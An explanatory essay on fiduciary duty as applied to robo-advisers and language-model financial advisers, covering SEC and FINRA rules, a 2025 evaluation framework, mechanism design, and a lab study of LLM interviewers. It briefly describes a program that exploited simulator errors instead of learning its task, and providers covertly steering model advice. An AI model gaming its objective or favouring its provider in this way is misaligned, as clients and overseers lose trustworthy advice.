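# Fiduciary Duty in AI Financial Advice: Client Intent, Incentives and Risk Communication as Measures of Loyalty

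## What fiduciary duty requires of a financial adviser

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is legally required to act in another person's best interest. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 also makes fiduciaries of investment advisers, the people and firms paid to advise clients on how to invest their savings. Their fiduciary duty consists of a duty of care, which requires competent advice based on a reasonable understanding of the client, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from putting their own interests ahead of the client's.

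Software now gives some of this advice. A robo-adviser uses fixed rules or algorithms to turn a client's questionnaire answers into a managed portfolio. A language-model adviser, built on the kind of model that powers chatbots, gives advice in conversation. A framework published in 2025 has three proposed measures for judging such systems: how well they find out what the client wants, whether the provider's incentives match the client's interests, and how well they communicate risk. Whether those are good measures depends on what fiduciary duty requires, which lawyers worked out for human advisers.

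### Why the law imposes the duty

Clients may not discover that financial advice was bad until they retire, and the adviser may have profited from it all along.

Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, trace the problem to unequal knowledge. The adviser understands the products, fees and rules better than the client, so she can't easily check the advice she gets. The adviser's pay may also depend on what she buys. For example, a bank manager can earn a high commission on a structured deposit that doesn't suit her, and a broker can earn more when she trades too often, a practice known as churning. Feng and colleagues also cite evidence that, among Canadian households, advisers' own investment preferences explained more of the variation in client portfolios than clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. The advised portfolios cost about 2.5 percent a year,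 roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which shift from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches.

A client could not notice a drag of 1.5 points a year from her returns alone. If the portfolio's yearly return has a standard deviation of 16 percent, a plausible figure for stocks, the uncertainty in her average return after T years is 16/√T. It would take some 450 years for that uncertainty to fall to about 0.75 points, the level at which she could distinguish a 1.5-point shortfall from bad luck. She could find the drag much faster by comparing fees, if she knew which fees to compare.

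Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose goals differ from hers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, describes the problem the same way in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). On this view, a fiduciary duty helps because it exposes a disloyal adviser to legal liability. That liability is fairly easy to incur because one of the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act requires the SEC to show only negligence, not intent to deceive.

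### Care and loyalty

Under the duty of care, the SEC expects an adviser to ask a retail client (an individual rather than a pension fund or a company) about her financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. In a continuing relationship, the adviser generally has to keep this information up to date, so a divorce or retirement can oblige the adviser to ask again. The adviser must also investigate the investment itself, and must then reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's best interest. The duty of care also requires the adviser to seek the best overall terms for the client's trades when the adviser picks the broker, and to monitor the account for as long as the agreed relationship calls for it.

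Cost is only one factor in the duty of care. An adviser may recommend the more expensive of two funds if its other features outweigh the price, and an adviser who picks the cheapest fund without further analysis fails the duty. This suggests that the duty would be hard to automate with a single rule.

The duty of loyalty concerns conflicts of interest, where the adviser can gain at the client's expense. The adviser must either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly, so that the client can give informed consent. Vague warnings aren't enough, so an adviser who already receives a fee for recommending a fund can't write that he "may" have a conflict.

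Disclosure has limits, and much of the later argument about automated advice depends on them. A client's consent to a conflict stops the conflict from being a breach in itself, but the SEC holds that consent doesn't satisfy the adviser's separate duty to act in the client's best interest. An adviser also may not rely on consent if he knows, or should know, that the client didn't understand what she was agreeing to. Some conflicts are too complex to explain to a retail client, and the adviser should remove these or reduce them until he can explain them. The SEC doesn't require advisers to verify that each client understood, only to make disclosures that put the client in a position to understand.

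The SEC slightly softened its wording on loyalty. Its 2018 draft required an adviser to "put its client's interest first". After a trade group objected, the final text instead prohibited an adviser from acting to "subordinate" the client's interest to its own. The final wording is easier to reconcile with the fees that every adviser charges.

The client and adviser can agree to limit the adviser's work, for example to a single retirement plan for a single fee, but they can't waive the fiduciary duty. The SEC confirms in a footnote that all of this applies to robo-advisers.

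### What brokers owe

Many people get their recommendations from a broker, whose main business is buying and selling securities for customers, and the law has treated brokers differently. Their traditional standard is suitability, which means a recommendation must fit the customer's circumstances, goals and willingness to take risk. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, splits this standard into three obligations in its rule *2111. Suitability*. The broker must have a reasonable basis for recommending the product to anyone, and also for recommending it to this particular customer. If the broker controls the account, a series of trades must also not be excessive when taken together, even if each trade is suitable on its own.

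A suitability standard can allow a broker to recommend an expensive product over a similar, cheaper one. For example, two funds might track the same index, with one charging 0.1 percent a year and the other 0.9 percent. If one suits the customer, the other does too in most respects, and a broker who earns more on the second has a reason to suggest it.

Since June 2020, brokers have had to meet a higher standard with retail customers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation best interest*, brokers must act in the customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made" and may not put their own interest first. They must explicitly weigh costs and disclose conflicts in writing. Firms must also have policies to reduce incentives that could lead brokers to favor themselves over the customer.

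SEC staff take the view, in a *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, that the broker's and adviser's standards "generally yield substantially similar results" for retail investors, though staff views have no legal force. The clearest remaining difference is that the broker's obligation attaches to a recommendation, while the adviser's covers the whole relationship and often includes monitoring the account. The brokers' rule is more prescriptive in one respect. It requires firms to eliminate sales contests and quotas based on selling specific securities within a limited period, whereas an adviser can often address a conflict by disclosing it.

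### From questionnaire to portfolio

A robo-adviser works through a short chain of steps, and each one can go wrong in its own way.

Robo-advice begins with an online questionnaire. SEC staff reviewed a number of these for their 2017 guidance on robo-advisers, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). Some services built a portfolio from little more than age, income and financial goals. Others also asked about investment horizon, risk tolerance and living expenses. Several forms gave clients no room to explain an answer, and there might be nobody to ask them about contradictory answers. In 2016, FINRA had urged firms to resolve such contradictions and to assess both a client's willingness to take risk and her risk capacity (how much loss her circumstances allow her to bear). The two can differ, since a client may be willing to gamble with money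 she needs for rent.

The software then converts the answers into a risk category. *Robo-advising* (2019), a paper on learning investors' preferences from their choices, cites an experiment in which Yook and Everett gave the same investors six standard risk questionnaires. The results correlated only weakly, so an investor's category could depend a good deal on which questionnaire she filled in.

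Next comes the portfolio. Many services assign the client to one of several preset mixes, often of exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a single share), as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers explains. The theory underneath is usually some version of modern portfolio theory, which trades expected return against variance, the square of the standard deviation. With one stock fund and cash, the simplest version gives

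share in stocks = expected return above cash ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Suppose stocks return 5 percent a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 16 percent. A client whose risk aversion is 4 should hold about 49 percent of her portfolio in stocks. If her risk aversion is wrongly measured as 6 on the questionnaire, she will be advised to hold only 33 percent in stocks.

After that, the software mostly rebalances. If a client starts with $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds and stocks fall by a fifth, her stock share drops to about 55 percent. The software then sells $4,800 of bonds and buys stocks to get back to 60 percent. It may also sell losing investments to cut her tax bill, which advisers call tax-loss harvesting.

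A language-model adviser can work without a questionnaire. The client describes her situation in her own words, and the model generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. What counts as likely depends on its training on a very large body of text, followed by further training towards replies that people or automated graders rated highly. Such a system can ask follow-up questions and use details that a questionnaire doesn't cover, but it can also answer without asking anything. It need not produce a risk score or a table of portfolios for an auditor to inspect. Developers can combine the two designs. Feng and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which generative AI handles explanation and conversation while analytical AI does the optimising. Whether the company that runs a general-purpose chatbot owes its users a fiduciary duty is a separate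 legal question.

### Whose interests the software carries

Software earns no commission and gains nothing when a client picks an expensive fund. But the company that runs the software may profit from that choice, and the company decides how the software works.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare robo-advisers with ad blockers, recommender systems and spam filters. They argue that the priorities of such systems lie in what they optimise, what they do by default and how their providers charge. One of their examples is YouTube's move, around 2011–2012, from counting clicks to counting watch time. Watch time was arguably a better sign that viewers liked a video, and it also sold more advertising. Both reasons may explain the change, and the code doesn't show which mattered more to the company.

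The portfolio formula shows how a provider's interest can enter the objective unnoticed. If the provider earns half a percentage point a year on money in the stock fund, and its engineers count that revenue as part of the client's return, the client with risk aversion 4 gets 54 percent in stocks when she should have 49. No client would spot the difference, and the allocation might well pass a suitability review.

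Conflicts of interest can also enter through the product menu. Even an optimiser with an unbiased objective can choose only from the funds on its list, and Feng and colleagues note that robo-advisers often favour funds from the institution that runs the service. They also warn that the sign-up process may steer people towards premium services. Other conflicts come from outside companies. In 2017 guidance reprinted by Morgan Lewis, SEC staff gave the example of a supplier that offers a robo-adviser its algorithm at a discount, when the algorithm directs clients into products that earn the supplier a fee.

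The provider of a language model can also influence its advice by writing standing instructions that the user never sees, choosing which product information the model can look up, or rewarding certain recommendations in training.

Many robo-advisers charge a percentage of the assets they manage and take no sales commissions. This removes one old conflict of interest, but the provider still benefits from managing more assets.

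### A 58-year-old and her pension

Ruth, an invented client, has just turned 58 and recently left her employer. She has $400,000 in its 401(k) plan, a US workplace pension, at a total cost of 0.3 percent a year. She asks an adviser whether to move the money into an individual retirement account that the adviser would manage. The new account would cost 0.8 percent a year, including the adviser's fee of 0.5 percent. She also expects to need $20,000 within a year.

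An adviser's duty of care includes considering whether the client should leave their money where it is. In their *Staff Bulletin* on account recommendations (2022), SEC staff doubt that an adviser could reasonably recommend moving money out of an employer's plan without considering that option. The adviser therefore needs to find out what the plan costs and offers. The staff also list protection from creditors, any holdings of the employer's stock and the ability to withdraw money without a penalty as relevant factors.

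The last of these affects Ruth. Under US tax law, someone who leaves an employer at 55 or later can generally draw on that employer's plan without the 10 percent penalty for early withdrawal. Once the money is in an individual account, the penalty generally applies until age 59½. Moving would therefore cost Ruth $2,000 a year in extra fees and perhaps another $2,000 in penalty on the money she needs soon. It might still be right for her if the plan's funds are poor or she badly needs someone to manage the account, but the adviser has to have such a reason. According to SEC staff, Ruth's saying she'd like to move isn't enough on its own, because she may not understand how the accounts differ.

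Loyalty concerns the adviser's own interests. The adviser earns $2,000 a year if Ruth moves and nothing if she stays, and has to tell her so in terms she can follow. Even if she understands this and agrees to the move, the adviser has breached fiduciary duty if the move was a bad idea. Ruth is only a prospective client when she asks, but once she signs up, the SEC applies the fiduciary standard to the advice that brought her in.

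A robo-adviser that collects Ruth's age, income and goals will build a sensible portfolio for a 58-year-old without addressing her actual question, which is whether her money should have left the old plan. She could at least put that question to a language model. Whether its reply would include questions about the plan's fees or the $20,000 depends on the model and on how its provider set it up.

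### Why designers look for proxies

Judging Ruth's adviser required facts about Ruth, her old plan and the adviser's pay. The law deliberately leaves the duty open in this way. Neither the Advisers Act nor the SEC's rules define it specifically, and when some commenters asked for rule text, the SEC declined because it preferred broad principles that advisers can fit to their own services. The SEC also chose not to expressly define "best interest" in its rule for brokers, according to the adopting release quoted in the National Law Review's *Regulation Best Interest*.

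A court or regulator judges an adviser's loyalty one case at a time, usually after the event, but a developer has to decide before release whether a new version of a system treats a hundred thousand clients better than the old one did. She can't tell from returns, for the same reason that a client can't. Returns may also be the wrong thing to measure, because the duty concerns how the adviser reached the advice, and a loyal adviser's clients also lose money when markets fall. She therefore looks for a proxy that she can measure in place of loyalty, which she can't measure directly.

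Regulators also rely on requirements they can check. The SEC requires every registered adviser to give clients a brochure that describes its fees and conflicts of interest. An examiner can easily check whether the adviser delivered the brochure, but delivering it isn't enough to fulfill the fiduciary duty.

A proxy for fiduciary duty can be stricter or more lenient than the duty itself. A test of clients' comprehension would hold software to a higher standard than human advisers, since the SEC doesn't make them confirm that a particular client understood a disclosure. A test of how well the system finds out what Ruth wants would be too lenient, because an adviser could learn everything about her and still recommend the account that earns him $2,000 a year.

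## The 2025 framework and its three measures

### Two forerunners

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Nay (2023) proposed in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* that the client simply tell the AI adviser to be her fiduciary.

Nay illustrates this with an imaginary client who gives an investing program a series of instructions. She first asks it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes huge risks with her savings. A 10 percent chance of $10 million has an expected value of $1 million, so the program chooses it over a guaranteed $900,000. Next she asks for the best chance of a comfortable minimum. The program reaches that figure on paper, with holdings that she can't sell without driving down their price. Finally she adds the words "serve as a fiduciary to me".

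The client's first two instructions were proxies for what she wanted, and the program satisfied both without giving her a comfortable retirement. Longer instructions wouldn't have solved the problem, since nobody can list every situation in advance. Courts apply the fiduciary standard to human advisers case by case and explain their reasons in published opinions. Nay argues that a model that has learned from those opinions could use them to fill the gaps in the client's instructions.

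This works only if the model understands the standard, so Nay tested several models on court opinions. The legal data provider Fastcase supplied more than 18,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the duty most, then had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, break them into steps. Each step had a situation, an action by the alleged fiduciary and the court's view of that action (positive, negative or unsure). In one case, a bank offered its own expensive mutual funds in its employees' 401(k) plan when cheaper equivalents existed, and the model labelled the court's view negative. The model reviewed its own output, and Nay dropped the opinions where the model wasn't confident of the result. Just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps each.

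Nay then showed language models each situation and action and asked them to predict the court's view. Only steps with a positive or negative label counted. The two labels were about equally common, so a model that always chose the same one would score around 50 percent. Curie, a small OpenAI model from 2020, got 27 percent right. The much newer text-davinci-002 got 73 percent, and its successor text-davinci-003 got 78 percent. Curie may have scored so low because the models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct.

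The 78 percent score is weaker evidence than it looks. The highest-scoring model had written the labels itself, and paralegals were still checking them when Nay published. In the bank case, several steps rest on the plaintiffs' allegations, so a negative label doesn't necessarily mean the court found a breach. Later models would probably score higher, but a model that can recognise disloyalty in a court opinion may still be disloyal if its provider instructs it to favour certain funds.

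Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, gave the job to the designer instead of the model. They set out six steps for building or auditing a system. A company that wanted to advise Ruth, the 58-year-old who is deciding whether to move her pension, would go through them roughly like this:

1. Context: establish what field the system works in and which rules apply there. Here that is investment advice under US law.
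2. Identification: decide whose interests the system serves. Ruth is a client, but the company also has duties to its shareholders, so the designer has to settle who comes first.
3. Assessment: work out what is in Ruth's interest, using what she does, what she says she prefers or direct measures of her well-being.
4. Aggregation: decide how to balance the interests of different clients when they conflict.
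5. Loyalty: check that the system pursues the clients' interests and follows the field's specific rules, such as those on conflicts of interest.
6. Care: hold the system to the field's standard of prudence. This includes checking the assumptions it falls back on when it has little data about someone like Ruth.

Assessment is probably the hardest of these. A designer could try to infer Ruth's interests from her past choices, but people often want a fiduciary because they don't trust their own choices. Trust law has a shortcut, the prudent investor rule, which requires trustees to invest according to modern portfolio theory and so lets them concentrate on risk-adjusted returns. This makes the software much easier to write, but it ignores a client's wish to avoid certain companies for political reasons.

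Benthall and Shekman also give an example of a proxy that they think could breach the duty of care. A social media company might measure its users' interests by engagement, or how much they use the product. If research had linked heavy use to addiction, a court might call that choice negligent. Because the law is unsettled, they describe their own procedure as necessary at best and "never sufficient" to satisfy a court.

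### Fiduciary duty as the first of five principles

The framework that Feng and colleagues published in September 2025 resembles a grading scheme. It has five principles for AI financial planning: fiduciary duty, adaptive personalisation, technical robustness, fairness, and auditability. Fiduciary duty comes first because it sets the purpose of the advice. The other four are meant to keep the advice up to date as the client's life changes, stable in volatile markets, fair between clients, and traceable when something goes wrong. An appendix divides the principles into fifteen metrics, three of them for fiduciary duty.

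The first measure is dynamic intent elicitation, which means finding out through continuing dialogue what a client wants and turning it into financial targets. If a client says she wants "financial independence", the software can't calculate targets from that alone. It has to ask when she wants to stop working and how much she expects to spend, and help her choose if she can't afford both. Feng and colleagues think language models could structure such conversations, but they warn that a model may interpret the client too literally or be overconfident, and so produce a plan that doesn't serve her purpose.

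Incentive compatibility concerns what the software optimises and how its provider makes money. A provider that earns money on each trade has a reason to encourage trading, and Feng and colleagues argue that Robinhood did so with its brokerage app.

Risk communication means telling clients, in a way they understand, what they could lose and how likely that is. The framework's example of poor risk communication is eToro, a trading platform that reduces an investor's risk to a number from 1 to 10.

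### From calculator to super intelligence

Feng and colleagues describe each metric at five levels of development. Level 4, the robo-planner, would handle taxes, insurance and retirement as well as investments.

| Level | Dynamic intent elicitation | Incentive compatibility | Risk communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculator | None | None | Numbers only |
| 2. Chatbot | Unstable, depends on what the user asks | Limited, affected by nudges in the interface | Generic disclaimers and warnings, no scenarios |
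| 3. Robo-adviser | Infers some goals in narrow areas | Constrained, vulnerable to training bias and opaque decisions | Standard risk scores, few scenarios, no check of comprehension |
| 4. Robo-planner | Robust across areas | Stronger, still affected by biased data | Personal estimates of losses and fees, reasons for the advice, teach-back |
| 5. Super intelligence | Anticipates goals the client hasn't stated | Full alignment with client welfare, transparent incentives | Explanations and alerts in real time, verified comprehension |

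For intent elicitation, the levels differ mainly in how much the client has to bring up herself. Ruth could type her balance and the two accounts' fees into a calculator and learn what the move would cost her, but the calculator wouldn't ask whether she needs any of the money soon. A Level 2 chatbot would answer her questions, though its answers might depend on how she worded them. A robo-adviser might conclude from a questionnaire that she is a "moderate" investor. A robo-planner should ask why she wants to move, find out about the $20,000 she needs within a year and connect that need to the tax penalty.

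Level 5 may not serve Ruth better. A system that anticipates unstated goals might infer that she wants to retire early and plan for it without telling her. If the guess is wrong, she may not notice for years. Feng and colleagues warn that too much personalisation could undermine a client's control over her own affairs. A careful human adviser would check the guess with her, which is what Level 4 already describes.

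The levels are clearest for risk communication, because they specify features an auditor can look for. A Level 3 system would give Ruth a risk score and some boilerplate. A Level 4 system would also show her what the score means for her own money. If 60 percent of her $400,000 is in stocks and stocks halve while bonds hold steady, she loses $120,000. It would also show her the effect of fees over time. If both accounts earn 5 percent a year before fees and she takes nothing out, the new account at 0.8 percent would leave her with about $91,500 less after 20 years than the old plan at 0.3 percent. The system would then use teach-back, asking her to explain the point in her own words. Level 5 adds "verified comprehension", but it's hard to see how this differs from teach-back, which is already a way to verify comprehension.

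For incentive compatibility, the ranking makes much less sense. Feng and colleagues rate the calculator "none", which puts it below a chatbot whose interface nudges people. A calculator's provider might choose flattering default values, but a fixed formula leaves it few other ways to steer Ruth. A product can become more capable without its provider's interests moving any closer to the client's. A robo-planner whose provider earns commissions could easily be worse in this respect than a simple robo-adviser that charges a flat fee. Feng and colleagues write that developers must engineer and verify fiduciary alignment because it doesn't come automatically with technical progress, but their table shows incentive compatibility rising with every level.

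They put early versions of the robo-advisers Betterment and Wealthfront at Level 3 and found no product that fully reached Level 4. Their Level 2 chatbots are mostly banking assistants that check balances and give template answers. A newer language-model adviser doesn't fit any one level. It might question Ruth like a robo-planner and then add a generic disclaimer like a Level 2 chatbot, while nobody outside the company that provides it knows what the company gains from the advice. The framework has no rule for combining such grades.

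### Rules for designers

Feng and colleagues also propose several rules that a provider could adopt or a regulator could impose.

One proposal in the framework is to keep engagement metrics, such as clicks and time spent in the app, out of the objectives that drive the advice. The framework compares these metrics with the target of a widely used health-care algorithm, which optimised for cost instead of health need and so referred too few Black patients. This may not be enough, because a company can build two versions of an adviser, neither of which optimises for trading, and release the one whose test customers traded more. The rule would also have to cover the choice of which version to release.

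The 2025 framework includes a proposed rule called "cost-dominance or justify" for products from the provider's own group. As defined, the rule lets the system recommend such a product only if it is superior on both total cost and risk-adjusted value, and the system must record the reason. A robo-adviser whose own index fund costs 0.2 percent couldn't recommend it over an outside fund that tracks the same index for 0.1 percent. This definition goes beyond the duty of care, in which cost is only one factor. The rule's name suggests a looser version, in which the provider may recommend the more expensive fund if it can justify doing so. That would add little to the duty of care except the written record. Both versions need a careful definition of total cost, since a provider can profit from a portfolio without charging a visible fee, for instance by keeping part of the interest on clients'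 cash.

Feng and colleagues want the reasons for all advice recorded in enough detail for an outside reviewer to reconstruct how the system reached it. The log should show what information the system used, which software version was running and why it recommended this option over the alternatives. For Ruth, a good log would include the old plan's fees, her need for cash and the early-withdrawal penalty. If the penalty is missing, the reviewer has found a failure of care.

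A log is less useful for detecting disloyalty. The framework accepts explanations that the software produces after the fact, and a language model could write a plausible case for either of Ruth's accounts. A reviewer would learn more by looking at a thousand clients in Ruth's position and checking whether the system moves those who would be better off staying. Feng and colleagues call for audits of whether recommendations favour the provider. But they also cite Charles Schwab's robo-adviser as an accountability success because of its documentation and compliance checks, even though Schwab had settled SEC charges in 2022 over the cash in its clients' portfolios.

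The system must check comprehension, so someone or something has to mark Ruth's answer when the system asks her to explain a risk in her own words. If the provider's software marks it, and she can't open the account until she passes, the provider gains from lenient marking.

The most demanding rule applies only to Level 5. Before wide release, the provider would have to present an "alignment case", modelled on the safety cases that developers of autonomous vehicles prepare, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The provider would have to show that the system's objectives, data and procedures for passing problems to a human all put client outcomes ahead of the provider's revenue. An independent assessor would then review the case. An alignment case suits fiduciary duty well because it would cover how the system arrives at its advice.

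It's odd, then, that Feng and colleagues reserve it for systems they call aspirational and ask only for transparent formulas, clear disclaimers and basic logging from calculators and chatbots. A provider could use a simple chatbot to talk Ruth into the wrong account.

### Two meanings of incentive compatibility

An economist would expect "incentive compatibility" to mean something else. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972 in mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for people who have private information. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains, each participant sends a message, and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. Hurwicz called the rule incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is every participant's best choice, whatever the others do. In symbols, if someone's true information is t, then for any false report t′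 and any reports by the others,

her payoff from reporting t ≥ her payoff from reporting t′

The Academy describes a method for deciding whether to build a bridge that gives villagers a reason to report truthfully what it is worth to them. Suppose the bridge costs $100,000, and all the villagers except Ana report that it is worth $70,000 to them in total. The village builds it if the reports, including Ana's, add up to more than the cost. Ana then pays the gap between the cost and what the others reported, which is $30,000. If the bridge is worth $40,000 to her, she gains $10,000 by saying so. Claiming $60,000 wouldn't change her payment, and claiming $20,000 would mean the bridge isn't built. If it is worth only $20,000 to her, exaggerating could leave her paying $30,000 for it. Villagers therefore do best to "put their cards on the table", as Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory*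 puts it. The drawback is that the payments usually don't add up to the cost of the bridge.

Feng and colleagues use the term to mean that the provider's and client's interests are aligned. Their definition doesn't mention truthful reporting, but the two are related when an adviser knows something the client doesn't. Ruth's adviser can judge better than she can whether she should move her pension, but he earns his $2,000 a year only if she moves it. If he cares only about money, he will recommend the move whatever he believes, so his recommendation gives her no information. Legal liability changes this only if the penalty is large enough. If he has a 5 percent chance of being caught, it would have to exceed $40,000 to outweigh even one year's fee.

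Removing a conflict of interest makes an adviser more trustworthy, but it doesn't make him more diligent. Suppose Ruth instead paid her adviser $500 whatever he answered, and he couldn't manage her money afterwards. He would have no reason to mislead her, but he would also have no financial reason to work hard, because he gets the $500 whether or not he reads the old plan's documents. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Roger Myerson with extending mechanism design to such hidden actions. In financial advice, this is roughly what the duty of care covers.

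Hurwicz's meaning also applies to what clients tell their advisers. If Ruth trusts her adviser, honest answers get her better advice. If she suspects that he pushes risky funds on anyone who admits to tolerating risk, she may claim to be more cautious than she is. A client who wants a product reserved for experienced traders may exaggerate her experience. Bad incentives can therefore interfere with eliciting intent, which Feng and colleagues grade as a separate metric.

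Feng and colleagues' version of incentive compatibility also includes problems unrelated to incentives. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) distinguishes disloyalty by a company, which may profit at its users' expense, from disloyalty by an AI system, which may pursue a goal its developers never intended. In the 1990s, for example, a program that was supposed to learn to land an aircraft learned to exploit errors in the flight simulator instead. Feng and colleagues mix the two when they list training bias and biased data as obstacles to incentive compatibility. A model could recommend one firm's funds because its training text often praised them, even if the provider earned nothing from them. Changing the provider's fees wouldn't fix that. A developer with a low score on this measure wouldn't know whether to change the business model or the training data.

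The term "incentive-compatible" would be clearer if it meant only that the provider does not gain by giving the client worse advice, with training problems tested separately.

### What the levels leave open

The framework has no pass marks or test procedures. For intent elicitation, it describes a robo-adviser's ability to infer goals as "partial" and a robo-planner's as "robust". Two auditors could watch the same conversation with Ruth and grade it 3 and 4 without either misreading the table. To settle which grade was right, they would need something like a set of test clients with known goals and a minimum share of those goals that the system must discover.

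Feng and colleagues compare their levels with the car industry's levels of driving automation, and note that those don't guarantee that a car is safe. But the driving levels do depend on fairly concrete questions, such as whether a person has to supervise the car. Feng and colleagues want regulators to demand more of a system as its level rises, so the missing thresholds are a more serious fault than they would be in a scheme meant only to organise discussion. A provider could avoid stricter requirements by arguing that its planner is really a chatbot.

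The three fiduciary metrics also don't quite match the paper's own account of fiduciary duty. In the main text, the duty involves three commitments: understanding the client, incentive compatibility and equitable treatment, which means giving clients with modest balances the same analytical rigour as wealthy ones. In the appendix, risk communication replaces equitable treatment. According to a caption there, equitable treatment is now part of "inclusive design", a metric under the fairness principle.

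The framework as a whole keeps the commitment, but anyone who grades an adviser on the three fiduciary metrics alone will miss it. This matters because unequal treatment can be a form of disloyalty. At the fee rate Ruth would pay, the provider would earn $2,000 a year from her and $50 from a client with $10,000, so it has an incentive to analyse Ruth's situation more carefully than the other client's.

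Benthall and Shekman discuss the duty of impartiality, which binds trustees and corporate directors. It forbids fiduciaries from letting self-interest or favouritism influence how they balance people's interests, but it doesn't require them to treat everyone equally. If advisers followed the same principle, a provider could give the smaller client a shorter analysis because her affairs are simpler, but not because she is less profitable. The provider could also openly agree with her on a narrower service.

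The main text also requires portfolios to stay consistent with the client's risk tolerance and risk capacity, and calls for the adviser to explain changes in a way she can understand. Of these, only the explanation became a fiduciary metric in the appendix. A system could therefore get a high grade for clearly explaining a portfolio that is too risky for Ruth's finances.

Accuracy isn't among the three metrics either, because Feng and colleagues put it under technical robustness. They stress that their principles depend on one another, so they would hardly call an inaccurate adviser a good fiduciary. But a system could ask Ruth all the right questions, gain nothing from her decision and make sure she understood the risks, and still get the early-withdrawal rule wrong. That error would cost her the $2,000 penalty without necessarily lowering the system's score on any of the three metrics.

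## A laboratory test of language models interviewing investors

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had 64 people play investors, talk to a language-model adviser and then rank some stocks. The researchers had written the investors' preferences, so they could check what the adviser learned and whether its advice led people to suitable stocks.

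### Three invented investors

The participants came from the researchers' university and had an interest in investing. Each received one of three investor profiles at random: a growth investor keen on healthcare, a cautious investor who wanted regular dividends, or a risk-taker who looked for undervalued companies in cyclical industries (those whose sales rise and fall with the economy). Every profile contained three preferences, which participants learned from a story of 150 to 200 words about the investor rather than from a list. They used the story to answer the adviser's questions.

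The adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It had a checklist of preferences to find out, such as industry and acceptable risk. After each answer, it judged whether it had covered the list and asked a follow-up question if it hadn't. A typical interview took about five minutes. A language model then condensed the answers into a client profile.

Next, each participant discussed four stocks with the adviser, one per conversation. For each stock, the adviser had the company's 2023 share prices, a summary of its business and its latest earnings call. Its job was to help the participant judge whether the stock was suitable, not to sell it. Participants then ranked the four stocks and rated the adviser. A financial expert had already ranked them by how many of the investor's three preferences each stock met.

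Half the participants compared an adviser that could see the client profile with one that couldn't. The other half compared two personas, both of which could see the profile. The "extroverted" persona was outgoing, agreeable and open to new ideas, but not very careful or anxious. The "conscientious" persona was the opposite on all five traits, so any difference between them may have little to do with extroversion. After the researchers dropped invalid data, 29 people remained in the first group and 31 in the second.

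### What the adviser learned

Takayanagi and colleagues measured what share of each investor's three preferences the adviser captured. They also had a human financial expert conduct interviews with the same instructions.

| Investor profile | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, dividends | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking, undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
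| Average | 85% | 70% |

Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taking investor. The human scores are rough because the expert interviewed only three people per profile, so each score is based on nine preferences. One more miss would have lowered a score by 11 points. The small sample makes the tie on the growth investor uncertain, but it hardly explains the 36-point gap on the risk-taking investor.

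Both the participants and the model contributed to the failures. Some participants confused growth stocks, whose companies investors expect to expand quickly, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company earns or owns. Others mixed up cyclical and non-cyclical companies. The model sometimes recorded preferences that the client had never expressed, especially when the client was unsure or inconsistent. For example, one investor wanted "consumer discretionary" companies, which sell things people cut back on in a recession, but also wanted non-cyclical stocks, and no company fits both descriptions. An adviser who noticed the contradiction could have explained the terms and asked again.

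The checklist made the model's task easier than it would be with a real client because it listed what to ask. Nobody would have told the model to ask Ruth whether she needed $20,000 within a year. The task was harder in another way, because participants had to speak for someone else in unfamiliar vocabulary. Real clients know their own lives better, although *One Size Fits None* (2026) notes that their answers about risk can also change from one occasion to the next.

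### Advice after a failed interview

To judge the advice, Takayanagi and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the four stocks with the expert's, using a rank correlation. This is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. Swapping two neighbouring stocks in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8.

Participants averaged 0.11 when their adviser couldn't see the client profile and a still weak 0.31 when it could. The average was 0.48 when the interview had captured at least two of the three preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't.

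Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that after a failed interview, the adviser actively directs people to the wrong stocks. I expect that happens sometimes, but their numbers don't establish it.

The averages imply that only about seven interviews in this group failed. If seven people ranked four stocks at random, their average would typically be about 0.2 above or below zero, so the advice may have been useless rather than harmful. A participant who confused growth and value stocks would also have ranked the stocks badly whatever the adviser told her. The same problem inflates the 0.48, which leaves out the most confused participants, although it is higher than 0.11 by a statistically significant margin.

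### Growth, but in two years

Explaining "cyclical" would have cleared up the contradiction about consumer discretionary stocks. Other conflicts remain even when the client understands every word, because she wants two things and can't fully have both. Feng and colleagues define dynamic intent elicitation to include resolving these conflicts too.

Suppose Helen, another invented client, has $60,000 and says, "I want it to grow, but I'll need it in two years." A good adviser would ask what the money is for, how much she needs, whether the date can move and whether she has other savings for emergencies. A careless adviser might skip these questions and average the two wishes into a medium-risk portfolio.

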